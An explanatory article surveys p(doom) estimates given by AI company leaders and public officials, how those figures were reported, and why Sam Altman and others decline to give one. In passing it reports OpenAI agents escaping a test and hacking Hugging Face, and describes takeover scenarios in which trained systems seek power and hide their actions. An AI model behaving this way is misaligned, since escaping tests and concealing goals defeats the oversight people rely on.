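# AI company leaders and public officials who gave p(doom) numbers, and the reaction

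## What does a p(doom) number mean, and which AI company leaders have given one?

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The "p" is mathematical notation for probability, and people usually state the estimate as a percentage. The term began as insider shorthand. Its earliest known use seems to be a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. It became widely known only in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about AI.

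Interviewers have since asked people who run AI companies for their p(doom). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has answered several times. Elon Musk, whose businesses include the maker of Grok, has given a figure, as did Emmett Shear a few months before he briefly ran OpenAI. Sam Altman of OpenAI has declined to give a number. Lina Khan gave about 15% while she was a US regulator.

All of these figures are judgements, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. The percentage expresses how strongly a person believes something, much as betting odds do. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and gives a figure of 10–20%, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). One person can also give quite different figures depending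 on what they take into account. In June 2024 Hinton put the risk above 50% based on his own reading of the arguments, and at 10–20% after allowing for what other people think.

### What a bare number leaves open

Someone who hears only "20%" does not know what would happen, by when, or on what assumption.

The meaning of "doom" probably causes the most confusion. It may mean that every human dies. It may also mean existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a world in which people survive under machines they can never overrule. Some speakers use it more loosely, for a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors might recover. A philosopher could even apply it to a future in which everyone alive lives well but humanity never achieves most of what it might have. One person's figure can change by a factor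 of ten depending on which meaning is used. The economist Noah Smith, in conversation with the podcaster Liron Shapira, recalled an estimate of 0.1% for total extinction and thought his figure for civilisational collapse would have been perhaps 1%.

A p(doom) number also depends on the period it covers. Justin Helps, who makes the educational YouTube channel Primer, told Shapira that he had put p(doom) at about 5% by 2040 and 70% by 2100, and warned that the numbers were loose. Quoted alone, the first figure would make him look fairly relaxed, while the second would place him among the most worried people in the debate.

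Then there is the matter of what the speaker takes for granted. A conditional estimate is a probability that assumes something else happens first, most often that someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. If only superintelligence could cause the catastrophe, the two kinds of estimate stand in a simple relation:

P(catastrophe) = P(superintelligence) × P(catastrophe, given superintelligence)

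A person who thinks superintelligence unlikely this century can therefore hold a high conditional estimate and a low overall one without any contradiction.

A hypothetical forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2040, and a 25% chance of catastrophe if they do. The chance of a catastrophe that comes about this way is therefore 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15, or 15%. The forecaster also thinks half of those catastrophes would kill everyone, so the chance of extinction from superintelligence built by 2040 is 7.5%, and the chance of extinction if superintelligence is built is 12.5%. Asked for a p(doom), the forecaster could truthfully say 25%, 15%, 12.5% or 7.5%. The answer also depends on the cutoff date, even if the forecaster thinks superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If it is 90% likely to be built by 2100, moving the cutoff to that year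 raises the 15% to 22.5%.

Bengio, a Turing Award winner, reasoned in roughly this way when he told Australia's ABC in July 2023 that he had arrived at about 20%. His inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity at scale. Those two numbers alone multiply to more than 25%, so something else in his reasoning must have lowered the total.

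A p(doom) estimate also depends on an assumption, usually unstated, about how people will respond to the danger. An estimate of the risk if companies and governments carry on as they are will be higher than one that accounts for the laws, treaties and safety research that growing danger might prompt. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, took such a response into account in June 2025, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" but that he was optimistic. Pichai argued that the higher the risk climbs, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent the catastrophe, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported. In the exchange as Axios reported it, Fridman put the risk at about 10%, but Pichai did not give a number.

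Surveys avoid some of these problems because every respondent answers the same question. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that future advances in AI lead to human extinction, or to similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within the next 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%, pulled up by a minority who gave very high answers. These results are a useful comparison for the figures below, though they are becoming dated because respondents had seen only the models available in 2023.

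A newer, much smaller survey produced far higher estimates. In February 2026, people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 respondents whose answers are public were leaders and prominent thinkers in existential risk and AI safety. People tend to enter that field because they already think the danger is serious, so the difference between the two surveys is not evidence that AI researchers in general have become more pessimistic.

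### Dario Amodei

Amodei's numbers have stayed within a narrow band since 2023, while the description of what they measure has changed almost every time.

The earliest dates from July 2023, when the journalist Jeremy Kahn asked Amodei at the Fortune Brainstorm Tech conference in Utah whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist. Amodei guessed that things would go really well, but saw "a risk, maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). Earlier in the session, he had sorted the risks of AI by how soon they would arrive: first bias and misinformation, then misuse of models that are good at science, and finally systems that act so independently that people struggle to stop them. He put existential risk at the extreme end of that last group. He did not specify what he meant by "go wrong", so the 10–20% could refer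 to that extreme or to almost any of the earlier problems.

Journalists now usually cite a range that Amodei gave three months later on a podcast, The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023). The chapter on the probability of catastrophe lasts less than three minutes, in a conversation of an hour and 49 minutes. Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All*, an episode of a technology podcast, soon afterwards quoted Amodei as putting the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site, reported that Amodei was concerned both that AI systems might malfunction or turn out misaligned, pursuing goals their developers never intended, and that people, organisations and states might misuse AI, for instance in ways that bring about large-scale conflict.

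This covers a broad range of outcomes. It would seem to include a war in which states fight with AI and wreck civilisation for a century before the survivors rebuild. Such a war would not count as extinction, because people would survive, or as an existential catastrophe, because the loss would not be permanent. Since every extinction is also a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, Amodei's probability of extinction cannot be higher than his 10–25%, and it may be a good deal lower. He has not given a separate figure for extinction in any of the statements quoted here.

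In September 2025 Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked Amodei for his p(doom) on stage at the company's AI+ DC Summit. "I really hate that term," Amodei replied, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. He then gave "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". The two percentages add up to 100, leaving no room for a mixed or merely disappointing future. Amodei was probably dividing the possibilities into good and bad, and his answer should not be read as a forecast of a defined event. The 25% was already the top of his range in 2023, so it was not an increase.

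Reporters nonetheless named a definite event. In its report, Axios explained p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. In a post about the exchange, which Windows Central reproduced, Axios said VandeHei had asked for the probability that AI "ends in disaster". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described the answer as a 25% chance of "a society-ending disaster". A few months earlier, Axios had interpreted the 10–25% range, alongside Musk's figure, as a 1 in 10 or perhaps 1 in 5 chance that AI "wipes away our species". That is much stronger than Amodei's claim on Bartlett's podcast.

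Amodei's dislike of the vocabulary fits with his later writing. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the risks of powerful AI, Amodei (2026) urged readers to avoid "doomerism". He meant the belief that doom is inevitable, which he called false and self-fulfilling, and more generally a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about the danger. His 25% figure is consistent with this, since it implies that disaster is quite possible but less likely than success.

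Amodei returned to the full range in June 2026, in an interview with Emily Chang for Bloomberg. The transcript service CEOInterviews.AI, in its summary of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), describes a 10–25% chance of "civilizational collapse" and says he thinks Anthropic's work lowers the probability but does not guarantee safety. "Civilizational collapse" is the summary's phrase, and Amodei may have used different words. He probably holds one rough view and sometimes mentions only its upper end, so the change from 25% in 2025 to 10–25% in 2026 does not necessarily mean he became more hopeful.

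His co-founder Benjamin Mann has given a lower range, 0–10%, on Lenny's Podcast in July 2025.

### Elon Musk

Musk's figure is harder to interpret because the press tends to repeat it without his original statement. In mid-2025 Axios reported that Musk had put the risk that AI could destroy the world "as high as 20%". Axios repeated that upper limit in September, this time as his p(doom), and a year later gave the figure as "around 20%". None of the three articles includes a date, a setting or a quotation for the estimate. The outcome it refers to also changes between articles. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the 20% comes straight after Hinton's estimate for human extinction, and most readers would take it to mean extinction as well.

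Compilations of p(doom) figures commonly list Musk at 10–20%, and at least one lists him at 10–30%. Without dated statements behind each range, readers cannot tell whether Musk revised his estimate or someone copied it carelessly. Axios articles kept giving his number as 20% into September 2026, but reporters' continued use of the number is also weak evidence of what he believed by then.

In July 2025, after the release of the model Grok 4, Musk said on the record that AI would "most likely" be good, but he gave no percentage. Axios quoted him as saying that he had also "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Taken literally, "most likely" means only that he put the chance of a bad outcome below 50%. The remarks are more informative about his attitude to the risk than about how likely he thinks a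 bad outcome is.

### Emmett Shear

Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, gave the widest range of the three. He too was speaking on Logan Bartlett's podcast, in a June 2023 episode, Cartoon Avatars' *Emmett Shear (Co-Founder, Twitch)* (2023). Most of the conversation was about Twitch, and the chapter on AI begins an hour and three quarters in, according to the notes to The Logan Bartlett Show's *Emmett Shear (Co-Founder, Twitch)*.

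Shear was discussing Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks catastrophe nearly certain. "I buy the chain and the logic," Shear said of Yudkowsky's argument, as 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic* quoted him. Yet he put his own p(doom) "between 5 and 50", and described the range as his "bid-ask spread". In a financial market that spread is the gap between the highest price a buyer will offer and the lowest a seller will accept, and it widens when traders are unsure what a thing is worth. On this picture Shear would pay up to $5 for a ticket worth $100 in the event of doom, and would sell one for $50 or more. In between he would rather not trade. (Nobody would be around to collect, of course.)

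Shear's answer was the wide range itself, and anyone who reduces it to a single number has to make a choice he did not. The midpoint is 27.5%, while the geometric mean, which suits quantities that vary by multiples, is about 16%.

Shear's idea of doom was also more extreme than most. "It's not just human-level extinction," he said in the same interview, but "the potential destruction of all value in the light cone", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI CEO*. In physics, the light cone is the region of space and time that anything setting out from Earth could ever reach. Shear was imagining an AI that spreads outwards and ruins the prospects of any other species it reaches. If that was the event he was estimating, his 5–50% excludes a future in which AI kills every human but does no harm beyond Earth, and his figure for human extinction alone could only be the same or higher. Amodei's figure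 needs the opposite adjustment, so it is misleading to list their ranges side by side and call Shear's a more uncertain version of the same estimate.

Shear gave the number five months before he had any role at OpenAI. The company's board made him interim chief executive in November 2023, after it removed Altman, and he held the job for about 72 hours (Taylor, 2023, *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman's replacement*). He therefore made the estimate as a technology entrepreneur interested in the subject, before he had seen anything from inside a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models.

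### The figures side by side

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave roughly 5–50% in a written interview in 2011, and Emad Mostaque, a co-founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, gave 50% in 2024. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gave a more precise estimate in September 2026, putting the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, Axios reported. Because Hubinger named both an outcome and a deadline, his figure cannot be compared directly with Amodei's, even though the percentages overlap.

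In the table, a blank cell means that neither the quoted remark nor the report of it supplies the detail.

| Who | When | Number | Outcome | Time frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | July 2023 | 10–20% | "this will go wrong" | |
| Dario Amodei | October 2023 | 10–25% | "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | |
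| Dario Amodei | June 2026 | 10–25% | "civilizational collapse" (wording of an interview summary) | |
| Elon Musk | | up to 20% | AI destroys the world (wording of Axios) | |
| Emmett Shear | June 2023 | 5–50% | "destruction of all value in the light cone" | |

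## What happened when public officials gave a number?

The best-known p(doom) from a serving US official is probably Lina Khan's 15%. She gave it in November 2023 on Hard Fork, a New York Times technology podcast, while she chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer-protection law. The hosts ended by asking for the probability that AI "will kill us all". Khan replied that she had to stay an optimist and would hedge toward lower risk. When asked whether her figure was zero, she said, "Maybe like 15%," and one of the hosts joked about techno-optimists in government.

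Earlier in the interview, Khan had said she was glad that such risks were not her job. She then discussed problems that were part of her job: scammers who use AI to clone people's voices, automated discrimination, and threats to privacy. The 15% was a personal guess she gave in passing, and no policy was based on it.

The follow-up question may well have influenced Khan's number. She had at first said only that she would hedge low, and a person who thinks the risk is real has to name a number above zero when asked "is it zero?" She might have said 5% on another day. Even with the hedge, her figure was three times the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

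Other people repeated the number without most of this context. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article in The Atlantic, Wong (2025) recalled that asking for a p(doom) had become almost common even outside Silicon Valley, and gave as an example that Khan "put hers at 15 percent". The figure is correct, and since Wong was showing how far the question had spread, it hardly matters for that purpose that Khan gave it as a parting guess. But the sentence omits her "maybe", her optimism and what she was asked, so a reader could easily picture a regulator who had studied the matter and reached a conclusion. At least one widely used list of p(doom) figures also includes her 15%, without a date or a definition of the outcome.

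Khan has continued to talk about AI mainly as a question of market power and consumer protection, at least in her July 2026 conversation with the economist Paul Krugman. When asked where AI policy had been heading before the change of administration, she described the FTC's worry that a few companies would control the chips and cloud computing that everyone else needs, according to the transcript in Krugman (2026), *Lina Khan on AI and More*. She also brought up companies that train models on people's emails and documents, and returned to voice-cloning fraud. She had chosen similar subjects in 2023, before the hosts asked about extinction.

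### Paul Christiano's estimates

Paul Christiano, by contrast, worked out his numbers at some length and published them a year before he held public office. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In spring 2023 he said on the podcast Bankless that there was perhaps a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which humans die, and overall closer to a "50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. Some listeners misunderstood the figures, so in April he wrote a post explaining how they differed.

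His broadest estimate was a 46% chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. This is close to the definition of existential catastrophe. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans die within those ten years at 20%. The three figures overlap, so they cannot simply be added together. They fit together like this:

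| What goes wrong | Probability | Part in which most humans die |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% | 11% |
| Most humans die for another reason, such as a more destructive war | 9% | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% | 0% |
| Total | 46% | 20% |

So most people are still alive ten years later in more than half of the probability Christiano gave to an irreversibly bad outcome. By "takeover" he meant that AI systems govern the world without sharing human values or caring much about helping people. He thought this future might not be terrible in itself, though humanity would have given up control of its destiny. He divided the 22% chance of takeover into a 15% chance that systems built by humans take over and a 7% chance that those systems stay under control but build smarter successors that take over.

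These estimates already allowed for people's efforts to prevent the danger. In the discussion under the post, Christiano said his 15% would rise to about 50% if nobody tried to avoid a takeover. He wrote that the numbers had "0.5 significant figures" and that on different days he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question. Only the 15% had much to do with his work, and he did not recommend deferring even to that.

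### The AI Safety Institute

The US government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency known for careful measurement. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment to a senior post at the institute. They reportedly feared that the institute would become less objective because of his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's long-term future. One source also alleged that managers had rushed his hiring.

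The evidence for a revolt is thin. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous people with "direct knowledge of the situation" and did not say whether they worked at NIST. When the appointment became official the following month, no employee had publicly announced a resignation over it, though some may have objected privately.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety in April 2024 and called the new leadership team "the best in their fields". SiliconANGLE (2024) introduced him as the team member people had called "a former AI doomer" and repeated his earlier 50/50 answer on p(doom). Other coverage also used "doomer" and gave the 50% near the top, with the breakdown into takeover, deaths and other disasters much further down, if at all.

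Two prominent critics of the AI industry objected on different grounds. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, wrote that Christiano had "pulled random numbers out of his behind". Christiano had admitted that they were guesses, so the two disagreed about whether such a rough guess is worth publishing. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, was more concerned with NIST's instructions. She argued that President Biden's executive order on AI had directed the agency to worry about "fantasy scenarios" when it should be looking at what people do with the technology. On that view, appointing someone else with no p(doom) would have been only a small improvement.

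Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that the executive order gave the institute. But he also sympathised with NIST's scientists, who would have to build tests for hypothetical dangers, and said it would be a shame if the best of them left.

Christiano was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for capabilities that matter to national security, and according to NIST (2024) he would also advise on measures to reduce the risks. The job did not require anyone to accept his 46% estimate, since whether a model can help someone make a pathogen does not depend on the tester's p(doom). But a tester who expects catastrophe might choose different tests or demand a wider margin of safety, so it was reasonable to ask how his beliefs would affect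 his judgement.

He stayed in government after the change of president, as a senior technical adviser at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He still held that position when he next gave numerical estimates of the danger.

### From government to OpenAI's board

On 9 September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both the nonprofit's board and the company's, but the foundation announced that he would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board. It also said that in his government role he would recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His main influence comes from his seat on the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which has formal authority to halt a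 model's release, a power over extinction risk that Khan did not have when she gave her 15%.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He argued that AI that automates AI research could improve itself very quickly, and that the way current training methods reward systems may lead them to seek power and hide what they are doing. He estimated a 4% chance of this within a year and a 15% chance within three.

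Both estimates are lower than the 2023 numbers, but they cover short, fixed periods that began that day. The earlier numbers mostly covered the decade after very powerful AI arrives, whenever that might be. The two new figures also imply that he expected the danger to grow. A 15% total leaves a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, if the world gets through the first.

Reporters described OpenAI's new board member in different ways. Axios called him a "safety official", while Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) used the old label, "doomer". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) described him as someone who had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Semafor's description is nearer to his reputation among safety researchers, many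 of whom regarded him as the main optimistic alternative to Eliezer Yudkowsky. He was an optimist by comparison, though he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

The harshest reaction came from people who share Christiano's worries. In the LessWrong comments on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, one researcher said they had resigned from Constellation, an AI safety centre where his ideas are influential. The researcher argued that AI companies had captured much of the safety field and that joining the board committed Christiano to not speaking honestly about them. Another commenter thought the role was defensible and trusted him to resign and explain why if that changed. When asked, Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard departure agreement, which restricted criticism of the company, and had never said so publicly. He added that he held no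 OpenAI shares.

These critics feared that a company would restrain Christiano, whereas the fear reported in 2024 was that his beliefs would distort a public institution. Some commenters also thought he had softened his language because he was now a director, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell how freely he spoke about risk.

### Three more numbers in November

Within about two months, Christiano was speaking more bluntly. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he told the audience there was a "maybe 20 percent" chance that problems with misaligned AI would stop them living normally within a year, either because they would be "dead or enslaved" or because of collateral damage. He also said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make a takeover "something like a coin flip".

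Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, combined these two statements. The article opens by saying that a coin toss may be the best odds of averting a world-ending takeover "over the next year or so". But the coin-flip estimate assumed the most reckless path and, in the words Wilkins quoted, had no deadline. The one-year estimate was 20%, for a wider set of harms. Wilkins also asked why anyone who believed such things would sit on an AI company's board instead of "ripping the wires out of the walls". Christiano had said in September that he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. Readers may doubt that it will, but serving on the board for that reason is consistent with his warnings.

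On a podcast with Dwarkesh Patel published on 16 November, Christiano gave another estimate, saying the chance of an AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He put it significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. Constantin (2026) reported that he stressed he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board, although the article's headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, identified him by his board seat.

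Christiano's figures of 4%, 20% and 10% are more consistent than they look. The 20% included collateral damage, so it should be higher than a figure for takeover alone, and 4% is closer in ratio to 10% (2.5 times as large) than to 1% (a quarter as large). Still, he had probably become more worried. He told Patel that hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month had affected his thinking, and he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. He wanted AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which he thought would take months at least.

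Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at the UK government's counterpart to the US institute, gave a figure of 50% in October 2026. That figure was conditional too. It assumed that someone builds superintelligence, and Irving offered it as a measure of personal uncertainty.

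## Why have Sam Altman and others refused to give a number?

Altman says he cannot predict the future well enough to put a percentage on human extinction. But he has described the risk in words for more than a decade, in terms ranging from "probably" to "very low".

### Altman's answers from 2015 to 2026

The first and most alarming of these answers came from Altman in early June 2015, when he ran the startup investor Y Combinator and had not yet co-founded OpenAI. On stage with the Airbnb executive Mike Curtis at that company's Open Air conference, he said, "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world," but added that there would be great companies in the meantime. Business Insider's *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* (2015) listed the line among the highlights of his remarks that day. Taken literally, "probably" means more than 50%, well above anything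 Amodei or Musk has said. The part about great companies suggests he was at least half joking. But Galef's *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (2015) noted that he also said he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research if he were President Obama, so he seems to have thought the danger was real.

After ChatGPT made him famous, Altman talked more about how bad the worst case would be than about how likely it was. In January 2023 he described it as "lights-out for all of us" (Bove, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT*, 2023). In July 2025 he told the comedian Theo Von that "no one knows what happens next" (Fortune, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*, 2025). That October he told Mathias Döpfner, the chief executive of the publisher Axel Springer, that the risk was "big enough to take seriously". Most people would take either a 1% or a 30% chance of extinction seriously,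 so the phrase fits a wide range of estimates.

On 30 July 2026 a reporter for the celebrity news site TMZ asked Altman on Capitol Hill for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reported that he called the odds "very low" but would give neither a figure nor a range. His plainest explanation for refusing was that anyone willing to name an exact number must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future. He answered off the cuff, but OpenAI's own agents had just escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, so "very low" was his view even with that incident in mind.

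He sounded more serious about a month later, at a G20 meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. He told Axios, in *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, that the world was "sailing in unknown waters", though he did not want to "go too doomer". On stage with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, he called OpenAI "the pragmatic centrists", who wanted to describe the future accurately without falling into "blind optimism" or "doomerism". That description fits a wide range of probabilities, because some people in the debate put the risk near zero and others near certainty.

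On 11 September, amid heavy news coverage of an Anthropic researcher's resignation and warning, Altman gave an hour-long interview to Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell. He told her that a 10% risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade was unacceptable (Shontell, 2026, *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?*), but the 10% was not his own estimate. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had given a similar figure that week, but for the next ten years (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). The end of the decade was the deadline in the resigning researcher's warning. Shontell's first article on the interview, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026), listed the ranges usually attributed to Musk and Amodei but no figure for Altman.

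Still, he insisted that OpenAI had never taken a risk like that and never would. If he meant it, he must think there is less than a 10% chance that OpenAI's own work kills everyone by 2030. He also told Shontell that no gamble with humanity is OK. Taken literally, that would rule out even a "very low" risk, and OpenAI would have to stop developing its most powerful models. He presumably means that the risk must stay below some limit between zero and 10%.

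Altman came close to describing that limit in an interview with Politico, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) covered in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept some ‘bad things’ happening*. He said developers should "accept bounded risks" that they understand, but not "the really catastrophic risk". He was distinguishing scams and ordinary hacks from catastrophes. But one model can enable many scams and also carry a small chance of catastrophe, so its developer has to decide how small a chance is acceptable. Altman also says that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible safety case, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). A safety case is a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough to use. To make one for extinction risk, OpenAI would probably need at least a rough idea of the probability it would accept.

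### His reasons, and the motives other people see

Altman's own record gives him some reason to be modest about prediction. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that he had wrongly expected far more disruption soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

Altman is less modest about other unprecedented events, however. In October 2025, the same month as the Döpfner interview, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he put "almost no probability mass" on a future in which AI does everything and people's lives lose their meaning, and "a significant probability" on the social contract having to change significantly (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025). He gave no percentages there either, but he evidently thinks he can tell likely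 futures from unlikely ones without a past record to go on.

Altman may also worry about what frightened people will do. He told Senra that AI could one day escape human control, but that people who are very frightened of this may want to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". A few weeks later he wrote that AI could go very badly if people lost control of it, or if one person, company or country used it to gain enormous power. Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, quoted him as looking for a "narrow middle path" between these outcomes. If he believes that panic makes the second more likely, he has a reason not to give a frightening number, though he has not offered this as his reason. SiliconANGLE thought his remarks about liberty were almost certainly a dig at Amodei, so business rivalry may have partly motivated them.

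The most obvious possible reason is pressure from investors. OpenAI was worth $730 billion at the time of the Fortune interview and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman said he would have no problem standing up to investors if he had to pause or stop development, and called the share sale "ill-timed", with none to come before 2027. Umoh (2026), in *AI's leaders have a problem*, was more sceptical of the industry as a whole. She pointed out that safety concerns conflict with commercial and geopolitical competition, and asked what it means to warn about a technology while racing to make it more powerful. Her question applied to Amodei as much as to Altman, and she did not accuse either of hiding an estimate.

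Another possible motive is a wish to avoid regulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez observed that OpenAI's position falls short of Amodei's proposal for a regulator, modelled on the one for US aviation, that could block or reverse a model's release. But OpenAI also backed a California AI safety law in August 2026 and asked for it to go further, which a company mainly trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to do. Legal liability is also a reason for caution, because a plaintiff's lawyer could quote a chief executive's own 10% estimate in court, but it is speculation to say that this explains Altman's silence.

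Amodei also has investors, regulators and lawyers to consider, and he gives a number even though he dislikes the term p(doom). So commercial pressure cannot be the whole explanation. It may affect Anthropic less than OpenAI, though, because Anthropic presents itself as the cautious company and a high estimate probably does less damage to its image.

### Hassabis and Pichai

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, avoids giving a number for a reason similar to Altman's. He told Lex Fridman in July 2025 that a p(doom) figure would imply a precision that nobody has. He said the risk is above zero and worth careful research. "Above zero" alone conveys almost nothing, since it covers both one in a billion and 99%. His call for research is more informative, because nobody would devote researchers' scarce time to a one-in-a-billion danger. Altman's "very low" is more specific than "above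 zero" because it places the risk near the bottom of the scale.

By contrast, Sundar Pichai called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but expected people to rally against it. People can only rally against a danger they know about, so if the executives who understand AI best are vague about how large the danger is, that response becomes less likely, or at least slower.

### Words, numbers and ranges

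Altman is right that statistics offer little help. If a forecaster often gives a one-in-six chance of rain, anyone can check whether it rained on about a sixth of those days. Human extinction could happen only once, so forecasts of it can't be checked this way. If it happens by 2100, nobody will be left to compare forecasts of 1% and 20%, and if it doesn't, that outcome will be consistent with both.

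Thoughtful people also disagree widely about the risk. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked forecasters and subject experts to estimate various threats to humanity. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts their answers into annual risks, excluding anyone who answered exactly zero. Compounded to 2100, the median is about a 1% chance that AI causes extinction, the 5th percentile is roughly one in a million, and the 95th is about 37%. Given that spread, it is fair to doubt that any one person's number is reliable.

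But readers can see the disagreement only because the participants gave numbers. If they had all answered in words, the person who gave one in a million and the person who gave 1% might both have said "very low", and a reader would have thought they agreed.

The US intelligence services ran into this problem in 1951, when analysts reported a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, a senior figure in the office that produced the report, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Although they had all approved the phrase, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

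"Very low" is just as vague. One listener may take it to mean 0.1% and another 5%. In a world of eight billion people, those probabilities imply 8 million and 400 million expected deaths, and a government would presumably spend very different sums to prevent them. Altman is still making a forecast when he says "very low", but it is harder to criticise than a number because almost any later evidence will be compatible with it.

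A better objection is that people repeat a number without its assumptions, as has happened to Khan, Amodei and Christiano, but answering in words does not solve this. In June 2026 TechRadar published Altman's eleven-year-old line about the end of the world as its quote of the day, in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (2026). Readers still cannot tell from his half-joking "probably" what he thought the odds were.

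A range is the natural compromise because it gives people something definite without claiming much precision. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates similarly argues for showing the whole spread of an estimate, because averages mislead when the probabilities behind them are uncertain by several factors of ten. He puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence at about 1.6%, but prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

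Someone might think the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, 1% or 30%, depending on which of three equally plausible theories about AI is right. The average, about 10%, is the figure to use for a bet, but under two of the three theories, the risk is 1% or less. "About 10%" and "probably 1% or less" therefore both describe this person's beliefs, though they would make very different headlines. Giving all three values would also show people that research into which theory is right could change the estimate a great deal.

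The usual reply is that an honest range would be too wide to be useful. Shear's 5–50% can seem to amount to "I don't know", and 0.1–30% would be even vaguer. But whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. If a government would insist on strict controls for any extinction risk above 1%, it would not need a more exact estimate from Shear, because his whole range is above that level. If it would act only above 10%, his range would not show whether it should impose the controls.

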